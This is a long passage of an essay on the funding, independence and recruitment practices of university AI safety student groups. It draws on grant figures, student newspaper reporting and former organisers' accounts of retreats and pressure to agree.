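Outside money can cause distrust even when the funder gives a group no instructions. A funder can influence who leads a group, because some students can't afford to organise for fifteen hours a week unpaid. It can also make one view of AI's dangers much more visible on campus than others. A group with an office and free dinners will probably recruit better than one without them, regardless of which has the better arguments.

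Dreiling and García-Caro (2025), in *Philanthropy, Public Funding, and the Future of Academic Freedom*, discuss a general version of this worry called the "channeling thesis", which holds that donors both support and control social movements because they decide which kinds of change get money and therefore get taken seriously. A donor can do this without giving anyone an order, so the thesis is hard to test on a single club. Critics can use grant records to show that a funder supports a group, but to show that it dictates the group's views they would need something like an email telling an organiser to drop a speaker, or several groups that lost their grants after changing their readings.

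### The Washington Post's figures and the funder's reply

In July 2023, Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI. The money had gone to students, think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research. A new fellowship offered undergraduate group leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance. Their groups could receive up to another $100,000 a year for expenses.

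An employee of Open Philanthropy replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the foundation accepted the total as a fair figure for eight years of spending on AI, if its work on effective altruism and existential risk was counted as partly about AI. But the employee said that under 5% had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone who took a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city, and most organisers received far less. Nearly all groups had budgets well below $100,000.

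The two accounts are compatible. Five per cent of half a billion dollars is $25 million, so students' activities received less than that, or at most about $3 million a year on average. Tiku's total is a good guide to one foundation's spending on the field that students were joining, but a hurried reader could easily have thought that most of it went to the clubs.

The foundation's published terms support its point about pay. At one stage, Open Philanthropy offered full-time organisers in the United States a starting rate of $5,500 to $7,000 a month, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year. Undergraduates organising part time got the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour, and most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. Someone who worked 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would have earned $9,450 to $12,150.

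The foundation also gave a budget from one American organiser as a good example of a typical group's expenses:

| Item | Approximate cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 | 37% |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 | 20% |
| Digital services such as Zoom | $200 | 3% |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 | 40% |
| Total | $7,500 | 100% |

This group spent less than a tenth of the maximum that Tiku reported, or $150 per member if it had 50 active members. But the budget leaves out organisers' pay, and paying one undergraduate for 15 hours a week would have cost more than everything else combined. The foundation also chose the example itself. The budget does fit the terms that Open Philanthropy published in 2025, when groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year, although the earlier terms gave a range of up to $40,000.

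The low cost of clubs also weakens the foundation's reply a little. At $7,500 per group, $25 million would cover the expenses of more than 3,000 groups for a year, so a small part of one foundation's budget can make a big difference to student life at many universities.

### What The Harvard Crimson found

*What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a spring 2023 Harvard Crimson investigation by Scott and Wall-Feng, is mainly about Harvard's undergraduate effective altruism club. Treating all its figures as spending on AI safety would give the wrong idea of how well funded the safety group was.

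| What Open Philanthropy supported | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year office for the Harvard AI Safety Team | $250,000 | AI safety |
| 116 organisers at many universities, autumn 2022 | $3.1 million | Effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects |
| One student's organising at Harvard, 2022 | $75,000 | Effective altruism, though about $14,000 went on the AI safety group's expenses |
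| A weekend retreat, 2022 | The venue charged about $5,000 a night | Effective altruism |
| A shared office in Harvard Square | $8.9 million over five years | Effective altruism |

The $3.1 million averages about $26,700 per organiser, but it could consist of a few full-time salaries and many small grants. The published total does not separate AI safety organisers from other organisers.

Open Philanthropy intended the $8.9 million office for around 50 people at organisations connected with effective altruism. According to Scott and Wall-Feng, it never opened. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, had signed the lease when Open Philanthropy put the grant under review, and was trying to sublet the space. Good Ventures, which pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $7.6 million for the same office in April 2023 in its record *Effective Ventures Foundation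 USA*. It is unclear whether this replaced the earlier grant or added to it.

The safety group's $250,000 was still a lot of money for a student club. It would have covered the typical group's expenses for 33 years, and it came to about $2,900 for each of the 35 members and roughly 50 course participants the safety group had around then. The grant also complicates the group's separation from effective altruism. Scott and Wall-Feng say the safety team is not an effective altruism organisation, but Open Philanthropy made the grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was to rent and refurbish the office on the team's behalf. A suspicious student who looked up the grant would have quickly found the movement's name.

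Trevor Levin, co-president of Harvard's university-wide effective altruism group, defended the spending by arguing that some problems are "much more talent-constrained than money-constrained", with AI safety as an extreme example. If donors have money but too few people to do the work, he said, they need a way to convert one into the other. He thought several people had joined the movement because of a retreat. Daniela Shuman, who helped run the club's introductory course, thought $1,000 would be well spent if it persuaded five talented people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research.

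This argument is reasonable if the spending changes people's careers. Shuman's example implies a cost of $200 per researcher, which seems too low given grants averaging $26,700 per organiser. The funder's evidence was also modest. In a survey of people doing work the funder valued, respondents gave effective altruism groups 6–7% of the credit they assigned to all sources connected with the movement, and most of that went to student groups. A few researchers could still justify a lot of spending if their work is valuable enough. But the argument is about whether donors get good value, and someone could accept it and still worry about the groups' independence.

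Some people inside the movement were uneasy too. The retreat's organisers sent participants a form asking how uncomfortable the spending had made them. Jōsh Mysoré, who had completed the introductory course, asked about the money spent on space, food and socials, "What is effective about that?"

An AI safety group is less exposed to that charge, because it doesn't claim to have found the most effective use of a dollar. In 2022, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy predicted that paying organisers well would seem more natural in an AI safety group, partly because people associate the subject with the well-paid technology industry.

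### Does the funder choose the leaders?

The clearest evidence on how organisers were selected comes from the funder. In 2022, Bergal and Zabel, two of the foundation's staff, explained their choices, having evaluated 78 organisers directly and offered funding to 47. Bergal's main criteria were that organisers should be open-minded and truth-seeking, understand their subject or know where their understanding was weak, and have enough social skill not to put people off. Bergal was wary of ambitious organisers who didn't know the material, because they could misrepresent it to a lot of people. A sceptical professor would probably agree with these criteria and share that concern.

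Zabel also cared whether organisers shared the foundation's goals. In principle, the foundation would fund anyone who did useful work, whatever their motives. But the results of organising are hard to measure, and Zabel thought people who believed in the goals would be more likely to stay focused. Zabel hoped it would rarely fund people "who are pretending to share our goals".

The foundation therefore preferred leaders who shared its priorities. A student who considered extinction risk a distraction from surveillance would have had little reason to apply and, presumably, a poor chance of success. Most charities choose grantees similarly, and a malaria charity has no duty to fund people who would rather work on cancer. But on campus the result can look much like a funder dictating views, because everyone paid to lead a discussion about AI may already agree with the funder.

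Some evidence points against direct control by funders. Edwards publicly dismissed the idea of an AI takeover while helping to run an initiative that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch, so the foundation evidently hadn't required him to believe in the danger. But an established scholar can risk annoying a donor more easily than a student who needs a grant for next term.

Another small example is Stanford AI Alignment's decision to stop giving away *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and one of the movement's most important texts. Tiku reports that the group stopped after reading a racist message Bostrom had written decades earlier, and doesn't mention the foundation playing any part.

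Application forms also give some idea of what a funder wants. Open Philanthropy had applicants promise to read guidance on members' wellbeing, and further advice if they planned an overnight event. Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, a form for experienced organisers seeking money for spring 2026, covers their goals, activities, hours and budget, but not how likely they think extinction is. Applicants must submit a budget for that semester only, though, so a group that wants steady funding has to keep applying. Organisers can guess what an AI safety funder would like to hear, and might avoid a controversial event without being told to.

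### Why Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates

In 2022, Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would generally rather explain an unconventional decision than avoid it because of how it looked. Two years later, partly out of concern for appearances, the foundation decided to accept no new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December (Open Philanthropy, 2024). It later clarified that graduate students could still be paid.

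The foundation's surveys of organisers had found that stipends increased their motivation and the hours they worked. For some, the money made it possible to organise at all. But organisers reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the payments. The foundation had also noticed that student groups in other fields rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organising. Organisers already had unusual ideas to defend, and it didn't want them to have to defend their pay too.

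Readers disagreed about the decision. One objected that the foundation was giving up something cost-effective to seem frugal, and that organisers would now find its reasoning harder to explain. Another replied that paying students weakened a group's appeal to altruism, especially when nearly every other student society relied on volunteers for the same work. A third wanted an exception for students with financial need, since unpaid posts favour people whose families can support them.

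Ending stipends removed the most obvious reason to suspect that an undergraduate organiser was speaking for a funder. It may also have left organising to students with money, who could be a narrower group than the funder would have chosen.

The change is also evidence that the foundation and students influence each other. Students who disliked the stipends had no vote at the foundation, but organisers reported their disapproval in surveys, and it helped to end a programme that the foundation thought worked.

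At the same time, the foundation moved its funding for effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism and kept funding AI safety groups itself. This has made the two kinds of support easier to tell apart since 2025, at least for new grants.

### Kairos and the money in 2026

In summer 2025, Open Philanthropy handed most of its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos, arguing that organisers needed more active support than a large foundation could give. Kairos offered each group in its mentoring programme an initial $500, then more based on a budget that organisers draw up with a mentor's help. Most groups spend the money using a card that has a spending limit and is managed by a partner nonprofit, so the funds no longer pass through a student's bank account. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as before.

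This should reduce waste and confusion about who owns the money. It also gives organisers more advice from people already in the field. Through its *Pathfinder Fellowship*, the nonprofit Kairos promises mentors who have worked at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and help preparing group members for AI safety careers. A Brazilian organiser quoted by Kairos believed that the group wouldn't exist without the programme. Kairos chose the testimonial as praise, but a critic could cite it as evidence that the group depends on Kairos.

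The sums have grown quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, a database copy of the grant record, lists $886,285 from Open Philanthropy to Kairos in October 2024. In September 2026, Kairos announced $50 million over two years from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. That $25 million a year is about as much as the foundation could have spent on all student activities in the eight years before Tiku's article. Student groups will get only part of it, because Kairos also runs research training, workshops and a residency, and plans an incubator for new organisations.

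In the announcement, Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". This is the most direct evidence of a funder's influence, though it concerns the nonprofit that supports the groups, not the groups themselves. The strategy includes starting groups at more leading universities and paying regional organisers to help several groups at once. Coefficient Giving can therefore affect where groups are started and what help they get, even if each group writes its own syllabus.

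More donors may not mean more varied funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. For most of that money, they rely on a very small number of advisers to find and vet projects. Levin's argument that people are scarcer than money looks stronger than it did in 2023, but the shortage now includes grantmakers. If a few advisers serve all the donors, a student group they reject may have no other donor to ask.

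### The case for taking the money

*High Tech, High Minded*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, defends this kind of funding. It argues that Open Philanthropy makes grants, not investments, so it has no financial upside, and that people in effective altruism often support regulation, or even a pause, that would cut AI companies' profits. It adds that the foundation funds people with different political affiliations and no agreed list of policies. The article also warns against an echo chamber that neglects present-day problems.

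The point about grants is fair, since funders earn no financial return from a reading group, but they may have other connections to the industry. Tiku noted that Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, was married to one co-founder of Anthropic and was the brother-in-law of another. By 2026, the field's future budget also depended on AI companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. These ties make "no financial upside" too simple a defence, though they don't show that anyone has changed a student syllabus to help a company.

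Support for regulation is better evidence of sincerity, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The foundation funds a variety of people, which counters the charge that it wants to help one political party, but doesn't address an AI ethicist's complaint that nearly all of them treat catastrophe as a priority.

Companies and national organisations support other student groups too. Stanford limits what a club may take from each corporation to $3,000, which suggests that sponsorship is common enough to need a rule. Anthropic supported Georgia Tech's hackathon track. Dreiling and García-Caro describe plans by Turning Point USA, a conservative movement, for a patriotic project at more than 2,100 schools and colleges. A proper comparison with AI safety groups would need the budgets of robotics or general AI clubs on the same campuses. The closest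 evidence is Open Philanthropy's own admission that paying for retreats, food and sometimes offices is unusual at some universities.

### What outsiders can find out

Students may find it hard to learn who funds a safety group. In August 2026, the main text of the Virginia AI Security Initiative's home page advertised a meeting with dinner provided but named no funder. This is weak evidence, since the group could explain its funding elsewhere or at the meeting.

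In April 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that it had recommended $5,873,322 in grants to student organisers since 2022, and it listed more than 100 universities and other places. It gave no amounts for individual groups and didn't separate AI safety from effective altruism. A professor at Yale could learn that money had gone to organisers there, but not to which club. For a different programme, Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* named recipients and described their work. There is a good reason not to publish what a 19-year-old earns, but a total for each group would usually reveal much less. Davies, the Harvard group's co-founder, told Scott and Wall-Feng that he didn't know whether he was allowed to disclose the size of his grant.

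The handover to Kairos has added a step between the groups and the original source of their money. A group can truthfully say that Kairos funds it, but a reader may not know that Kairos gets its money from Coefficient Giving, or that Coefficient Giving used to be Open Philanthropy. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported in December 2025 that critical press coverage had bothered the foundation, which had recently hired political communications staff and changed its name.

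The investigations, grant records and university rules cited here describe no case of a faculty body, student government or university taking action over a safety group's funding. General fundraising rules still apply. At least one university treats Coefficient Giving as an ordinary source of grants. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* advertised the foundation's funding for work on AI risk, though not specifically for student groups.

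Groups and funders could make independence much easier to judge by publishing:

- how much the group received each year, what share of its income that was, and where the money originally came from
- whether anyone paid the organisers, including stipends that never passed through the club's account
- any conditions on the money, and whether anyone outside the group approves its speakers, readings or public statements
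- the funder's criteria for choosing organisers and renewing grants, with anonymous reasons for refusals

Organisers could cover most of the first three items in a paragraph. For example, a group might write that Kairos gave it $7,500 from Coefficient Giving, that this was 90% of its income, that no organiser was paid, and that members chose the readings themselves. Only a funder can provide the last item, which would be the most useful for judging whether funders support groups or control them. If groups that spent a semester studying surveillance, or publicly criticised Coefficient Giving, got their grants renewed as often as the others, critics would have much less reason to suspect that funding depended on a group's views.

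## What student newspapers and former organisers say about recruitment

One complaint about recruitment is that students come to believe in AI risk because of the dinners, friendships and career help rather than the arguments. A group could face this complaint even if it chose its own readings and published every grant. Former organisers have made the complaint most fully about effective altruism clubs, and former participants have made it about high school programmes that Open Philanthropy also funded. Very little of the published testimony is about student AI safety groups.

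### From a free dinner to a career

The complaint is about a gradual process. A student comes to a free event, where the organisers encourage people to apply for a course with limited places. Getting in feels like an achievement. The course meets every week, often over a meal, and some participants become friends. The keenest go on a free trip to a retreat or conference, where they meet people who can offer advice and introductions. Tiku noted that AI safety clubs also help members find jobs in AI start-ups and safety nonprofits. By then, the student's friends and the people who can help their career may share one view of AI, and it could be much harder to say "I don't believe this any more" than it would have been in the first week.

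Most of this is ordinary for a student club. According to its *Technical Fellowship* course page, the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) offers a weekly two-hour session with lunch or dinner, and suggests that people who already know the readings try its research groups. Recruitment becomes manipulative when organisers hide what they want, or when friendship and help depend on agreement.

| Step | Ordinary recruitment | Manipulation |
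|---|---|---|
| Free event | The invitation mentions both the dinner and the club's purpose | Organisers advertise a general AI social and keep the purpose to themselves |
| Selective course | Places are limited because facilitators are scarce | Organisers exaggerate how selective the course is, or pick people who seem easy to persuade |
| Friendship | People who meet every week get to know each other | Members are warm to those who agree and cold to those who don't |
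| Retreat | Participants hear talks and have time to argue and rest | Organisers exclude critics, tire people out and then ask for a commitment |
| Career help | Anyone who wants to do the work can get advice | Students have to profess a belief about extinction to get an introduction |
| Leaving | A member stops coming and keeps their friends | Organisers treat the person as ignorant or disloyal |

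Career help is the hardest step to judge. An AI safety group can reasonably reserve introductions to AI safety organisations for people who want to work there. But a fair organiser would also help a student who wants to study how neural networks work internally, even if that student thinks extinction is very unlikely.

Keeping a database of promising recruits is another borderline practice. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it acceptable as long as organisers were open about it and asked people which opportunities they wanted to hear about.

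### An organiser's account from Columbia

The most detailed criticism comes from a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism club, who published an essay in 2023 after resigning. The student had been intrigued to hear that the club was a cult, and loved its introductory course. Three months after getting involved, the student went on a paid trip to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for people who wanted to build longtermist groups. People there talked confidently about unfamiliar ideas. Almost everyone seemed to think AI safety was the most important cause, and the student, who mostly nodded, went home convinced.

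The student began to have doubts several months later, after rereading some critics of the movement. The essay argues that retreats make people worse at resisting weak arguments. Participants are in an unfamiliar place where disagreeing makes them stand out, and they have no time to look anything up. If they check the arguments afterwards, they already believe the conclusion. The writer also found that people who doubted AI risk had to explain why, while nobody asked believers to justify themselves.

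As president, the student treated other people similarly. At the end of one introductory course, five participants each named what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. The president pushed the two who chose AI safety towards conferences and advanced courses, though neither had any background in AI, and did not follow up with the other three. The president also ran a retreat for beginners from four universities, and afterwards felt like a failure because nobody had left convinced.

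This confession is the most persuasive part of the essay, since the writer had little reason to make it up. It also shows how a club can become uniform without anyone lying. If organisers give more attention to people who agree with them, those people stay and become the next organisers. After a few years, a new member could easily conclude that everyone who thinks hard about AI ends up worrying about it.

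The writer was less sure about the cause and suspected that the essay overstated facilitators' influence, because the people who stayed may have held similar views from the start. The essay draws mainly on one club, along with conversations with organisers at other selective American universities. Leaving also seems to have been less of a loss for the writer than the general complaint would suggest, as the writer planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organisers.

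A commenter who had helped to restart an effective altruism club at another university left because other members wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety, and became almost completely estranged from people whose company they had enjoyed. Members who prioritised AI seemed to get more recognition, better connections and more funding. The commenter felt sure they could get a grant by pretending to share that priority, but never tried. The commenter was still grateful for a few productive conversations, particularly with a senior member who worked on AI safety.

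Both accounts are personal testimony about effective altruism clubs. One complaint is that a student may join to help poor people and find, some weeks later, that the organisers mainly want to talk about AI. Some members of Stanford's club had felt this way before Mukobi and the other organisers split off the AI work. This complaint applies much less to AI safety groups, because students who join one know that the group is about AI. The complaints about retreats and about deferring to confident people could apply to either kind of group.

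### How people in the movement replied

Jessica McCurdy, leader of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team (CEA, 2023), had similar worries. McCurdy replied that the team interviewed organisers and put counterarguments to them. One of the most common reasons for refusing support was that applicants agreed with the movement's ideas but didn't understand them. The team told these applicants to study the arguments and reapply later.

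This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the charity only wants believers. But an interview with an organiser can't show what will happen at a retreat six months later, and the organiser's club may still favour members who agree.

McCurdy also defended retreats, arguing that students rarely have time to think about changing their lives and that meeting people who have done it makes it seem possible. McCurdy's own first retreats were intense, and McCurdy often felt out of place but didn't regret going. McCurdy was glad to have another community to return to, which a student whose friends are all in the club doesn't have.

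In another reply, someone who had felt pressure to hold certain views about AI risk pointed to how clubs measure success, since new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. This person's main suggestion was to make AI safety a separate movement. Others feared that this would leave both movements with less disagreement.

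Clubs may also drift towards AI because, as Trevor Levin argued at Harvard, the field needs people more than money. A club that judges itself by how many people it recruits may favour a cause that needs recruits, whether or not that cause is the most important one.

Many campuses now have separate AI safety clubs, and a club whose members all joined for AI safety may have nobody who wants to argue for malaria prevention.

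Perhaps the most useful reply came from a commenter who had worked at workshops on how to think more clearly. The workshops were deliberately intense, to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. Many of the staff were very worried about existential risk, but the commenter never heard them apply the techniques to AI safety. They taught methods and let participants draw their own conclusions. An AI safety retreat has to discuss AI safety, but it could leave career decisions until after the retreat.

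### Penn, Toronto and two summer programmes

*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street, covers effective altruism clubs and programmes for high school students. One programme, the Atlas Fellowship, chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from over 4,000 applicants in 2022. They spent 12 days in a former sorority house in Berkeley and could receive scholarships of up to $50,000. The money came from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

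Samuel Ratnam attended Atlas and another high school programme, Non-Trivial, and said Non-Trivial's worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". But he went back as a facilitator, tried to persuade others about AI safety, and now does alignment research. His career is consistent with both a critic's view that the indoctrination worked well and a supporter's view that he sees the programme's faults and still finds the arguments sound.

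Crystal Lin used to be a co-president of the University of Toronto's effective altruism club. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the club money and put her in touch with mentors, whom she found "proselytize–y". The club was supposed to introduce students to ideas, but she found it hard to do so without implying that they should choose their careers accordingly. She still found the ideas interesting but quit because "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

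Others in the movement do sometimes talk about students this way. When Hazem Hassan, the president of Penn's effective altruism club, asked online for advice about reviving it, one person replied that they hoped it would create "value-aligned, high-agency kids". Hassan himself explained that persuading others to donate or work on AI safety multiplies an organiser's impact, and he also wanted the club to be fun.

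The most disturbing account in the feature comes from a former Atlas participant, whom the magazine calls Alice. She said an instructor took her aside on the last night after learning she was a feminist. He set a timer, told her she could leave when it went off, and argued that biology might explain why men did better in logical work and in effective altruism. She was crying by the time it went off, but stayed to argue. Alice later limited her contact with the movement. She asked for a pseudonym because of the backlash she had already received for criticising it.

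The article includes no response from the instructor or Atlas. If Alice's account is accurate, the instructor's behaviour went far beyond ordinary recruitment, especially as he was teaching at a camp for teenagers. Her account doesn't show that university clubs behave like this, but it does show why telling someone they are free to leave isn't enough when the person saying so has more power.

Some people in the feature were glad of what they had found. Evan Osgood became convinced at Atlas that alignment was a serious problem, and now studies attacks on language models with a Penn professor. He also works for a nonprofit that helps Ukrainian refugees. According to the magazine, members see the movement as one of the few places where they can discuss the future sanely.

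Friendship alone doesn't explain Hassan's recruitment. He discovered effective altruism in high school, but when he got to Penn and joined the club's Slack, nobody was there because the previous organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. He read the movement's online forums by himself, and a forecasting study particularly alarmed him. The forums may have influenced him, but there was no active campus club to pressure him. He also appears to be one of the two students behind *Help (re)start AI safety at UPenn*, the August 2026 appeal for a separate AI safety group, so students there may soon meet the same organiser in both clubs.

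### A retreat for AI safety groups

*Are we cooked?* is closer to the subject, because the MIT and Harvard AI safety groups ran the workshop it describes. The weekend was in some ways like the Columbia student's retreat, and according to the post, such workshops usually take place somewhere fairly remote and cover participants' costs. The Carnegie Mellon student who wrote the post spent nearly all of the second day, from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m., thinking and talking to people, and then fell ill. Many speakers expected AI to automate research within two or three years. Only one of the second day's speakers was an academic.

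The student wanted to go to graduate school and had never expected much opposition. At the workshop, people questioned whether an academic career would have enough impact. The student felt "alone" for a couple of days afterwards, and learned that others who attended these events had felt the same.

But the student disagreed openly and still planned to go to graduate school. On the bus home, the student argued with people about how soon superintelligence would arrive and the reasons for their beliefs. The one academic speaker suggested that students start a doctorate only when they have something they need to teach others. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a student can hear many alarming forecasts at a retreat and still make up their own mind.

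### Student newspapers mostly cover something else

Brief searches of student newspapers at Stanford, Yale, Princeton, Brown, Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago found only one article from 2025 or 2026 that was clearly about an AI safety group. The searches did not cover Michigan or Toronto, and a longer search might find more. This result is not evidence that student journalists either distrust or approve of these groups.

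The exception was the neutral September 2025 report in the Yale Daily News. Yejun Yun, a co-founder of Yale's alignment group, said the club wanted members to leave knowing how AI works, how it might develop and how people might control it. The article also covered Yale's AI policy club and a general AI club with about 400 people on its mailing list. It quoted club leaders but no former members, and did not include who funded the alignment group. It is useful to a first-year student choosing a club, but isn't enough to judge whether the club recruits fairly.

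The harshest reporting has tended to focus on effective altruism, as in the 2023 Harvard Crimson investigation of funding and the Penn feature. The Crimson had published a neutral article about Harvard's AI safety group that same spring. Readers may not always distinguish the effective altruism club from the AI safety group, particularly when they share organisers.

Some recent opinion writing discusses AI risk but not recruitment. In September 2026, The Daily Pennsylvanian printed *Existential risk shouldn't be hand-waved away* (Hellwig, 2026), a doctoral student's letter responding to its coverage of the future of AI. *Stop sending us emails about your new AI thing* (2026), a column in The Daily Princetonian, accepts that possible human extinction deserves some concern, but objects to how often discussions of AI turn up in Princeton inboxes. Organisers who rely on mailing lists should probably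 take that objection seriously.

Other articles show that student groups are not the only ones bringing AI risk to campus. *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* (Owens Pierre, 2026) reported on a talk at Yale by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. The Buckley Institute hosted the talk and had originally planned a debate with a former government adviser on AI. *Enhance but not replace* (Santiago, 2026) looked at how two student groups at Brown were responding to the use of AI. One student said that members of a club that works for clients took pride in developing their own skills without AI.

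In November, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) covered a talk that drew about 200 people at Stanford and was sponsored by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI. Asked for career advice, Coxon said that technically minded students had one year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and "after that, it's all politics for all of us". A student who believed this might rush to leave university. Coxon may be sincere, but an organiser who repeats such a forecast to a 19-year-old should say how uncertain it is and mention options that are easier to reverse, such as a summer job or a leave of absence.

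### Safeguards and whether they work

The easiest safeguard is for groups to be open about their aims, as the Harvard and Irvine groups and others already are. Virginia AI Security Initiative says on its home page that it aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI and connect members with careers in alignment and policy. Brown University's *AIRES @ Brown* describes a combined ethics and safety club and lists preparing students for AI safety careers among its purposes. The University of Toronto Department of Economics' *Studying AI safety through student collaboration*, a favourable profile of the founder of the university's AI safety group, mentions that Kairos provided the start-up money. Students who read these pages know roughly what they are joining, but not how the organisers will treat them if they disagree.

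Groups can also be honest about how selective their events are, which makes students less likely to mistake an invitation for proof of exceptional talent. An organiser quoted by the CEA Groups Team had badly misjudged the odds of getting into effective altruism conferences. The conferences accepted about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, and a Bay Area event in 2025 accepted about half of first-time undergraduates.

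Critical readings are harder to find. A commenter on the Columbia essay complained that an effective altruism group's list of AI safety readings was helpful but linked to no substantial criticism. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted the syllabus for its policy course from Harvard's and publishes the draft, which lets sceptics check what is missing. But groups that adapt each other's syllabuses may also copy their omissions. Stanford's regular course, which tells students whose views dominate the literature, would be a good model. A group could also invite someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and give that person as much time as the visiting safety researcher.

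Career help can be optional. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative plans office hours where members can ask for advice, alongside technical workshops and talks. Students who only want the workshops can presumably skip the office hours. A commenter on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* praised the University of Chicago's group for giving beginners their first experience of research. That experience is useful to students who later choose another field, so it puts less pressure on them than training for one particular job.

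There is almost no evidence that these safeguards prevent the problems former organisers describe. McCurdy's team was still analysing the effects of its programmes in 2023, and none of the groups discussed here has published a comparison of recruitment with and without the safeguards.

On the flight to the workshop, the Carnegie Mellon student wrote down their views. Organisers could ask everyone to do the same privately before a retreat, then send an anonymous survey three months later asking what had changed, why, and whether people had felt able to disagree. A survey on the last night would be much less useful because doubts can take time to form. The Columbia student went home from San Francisco convinced and began to doubt only after several months.
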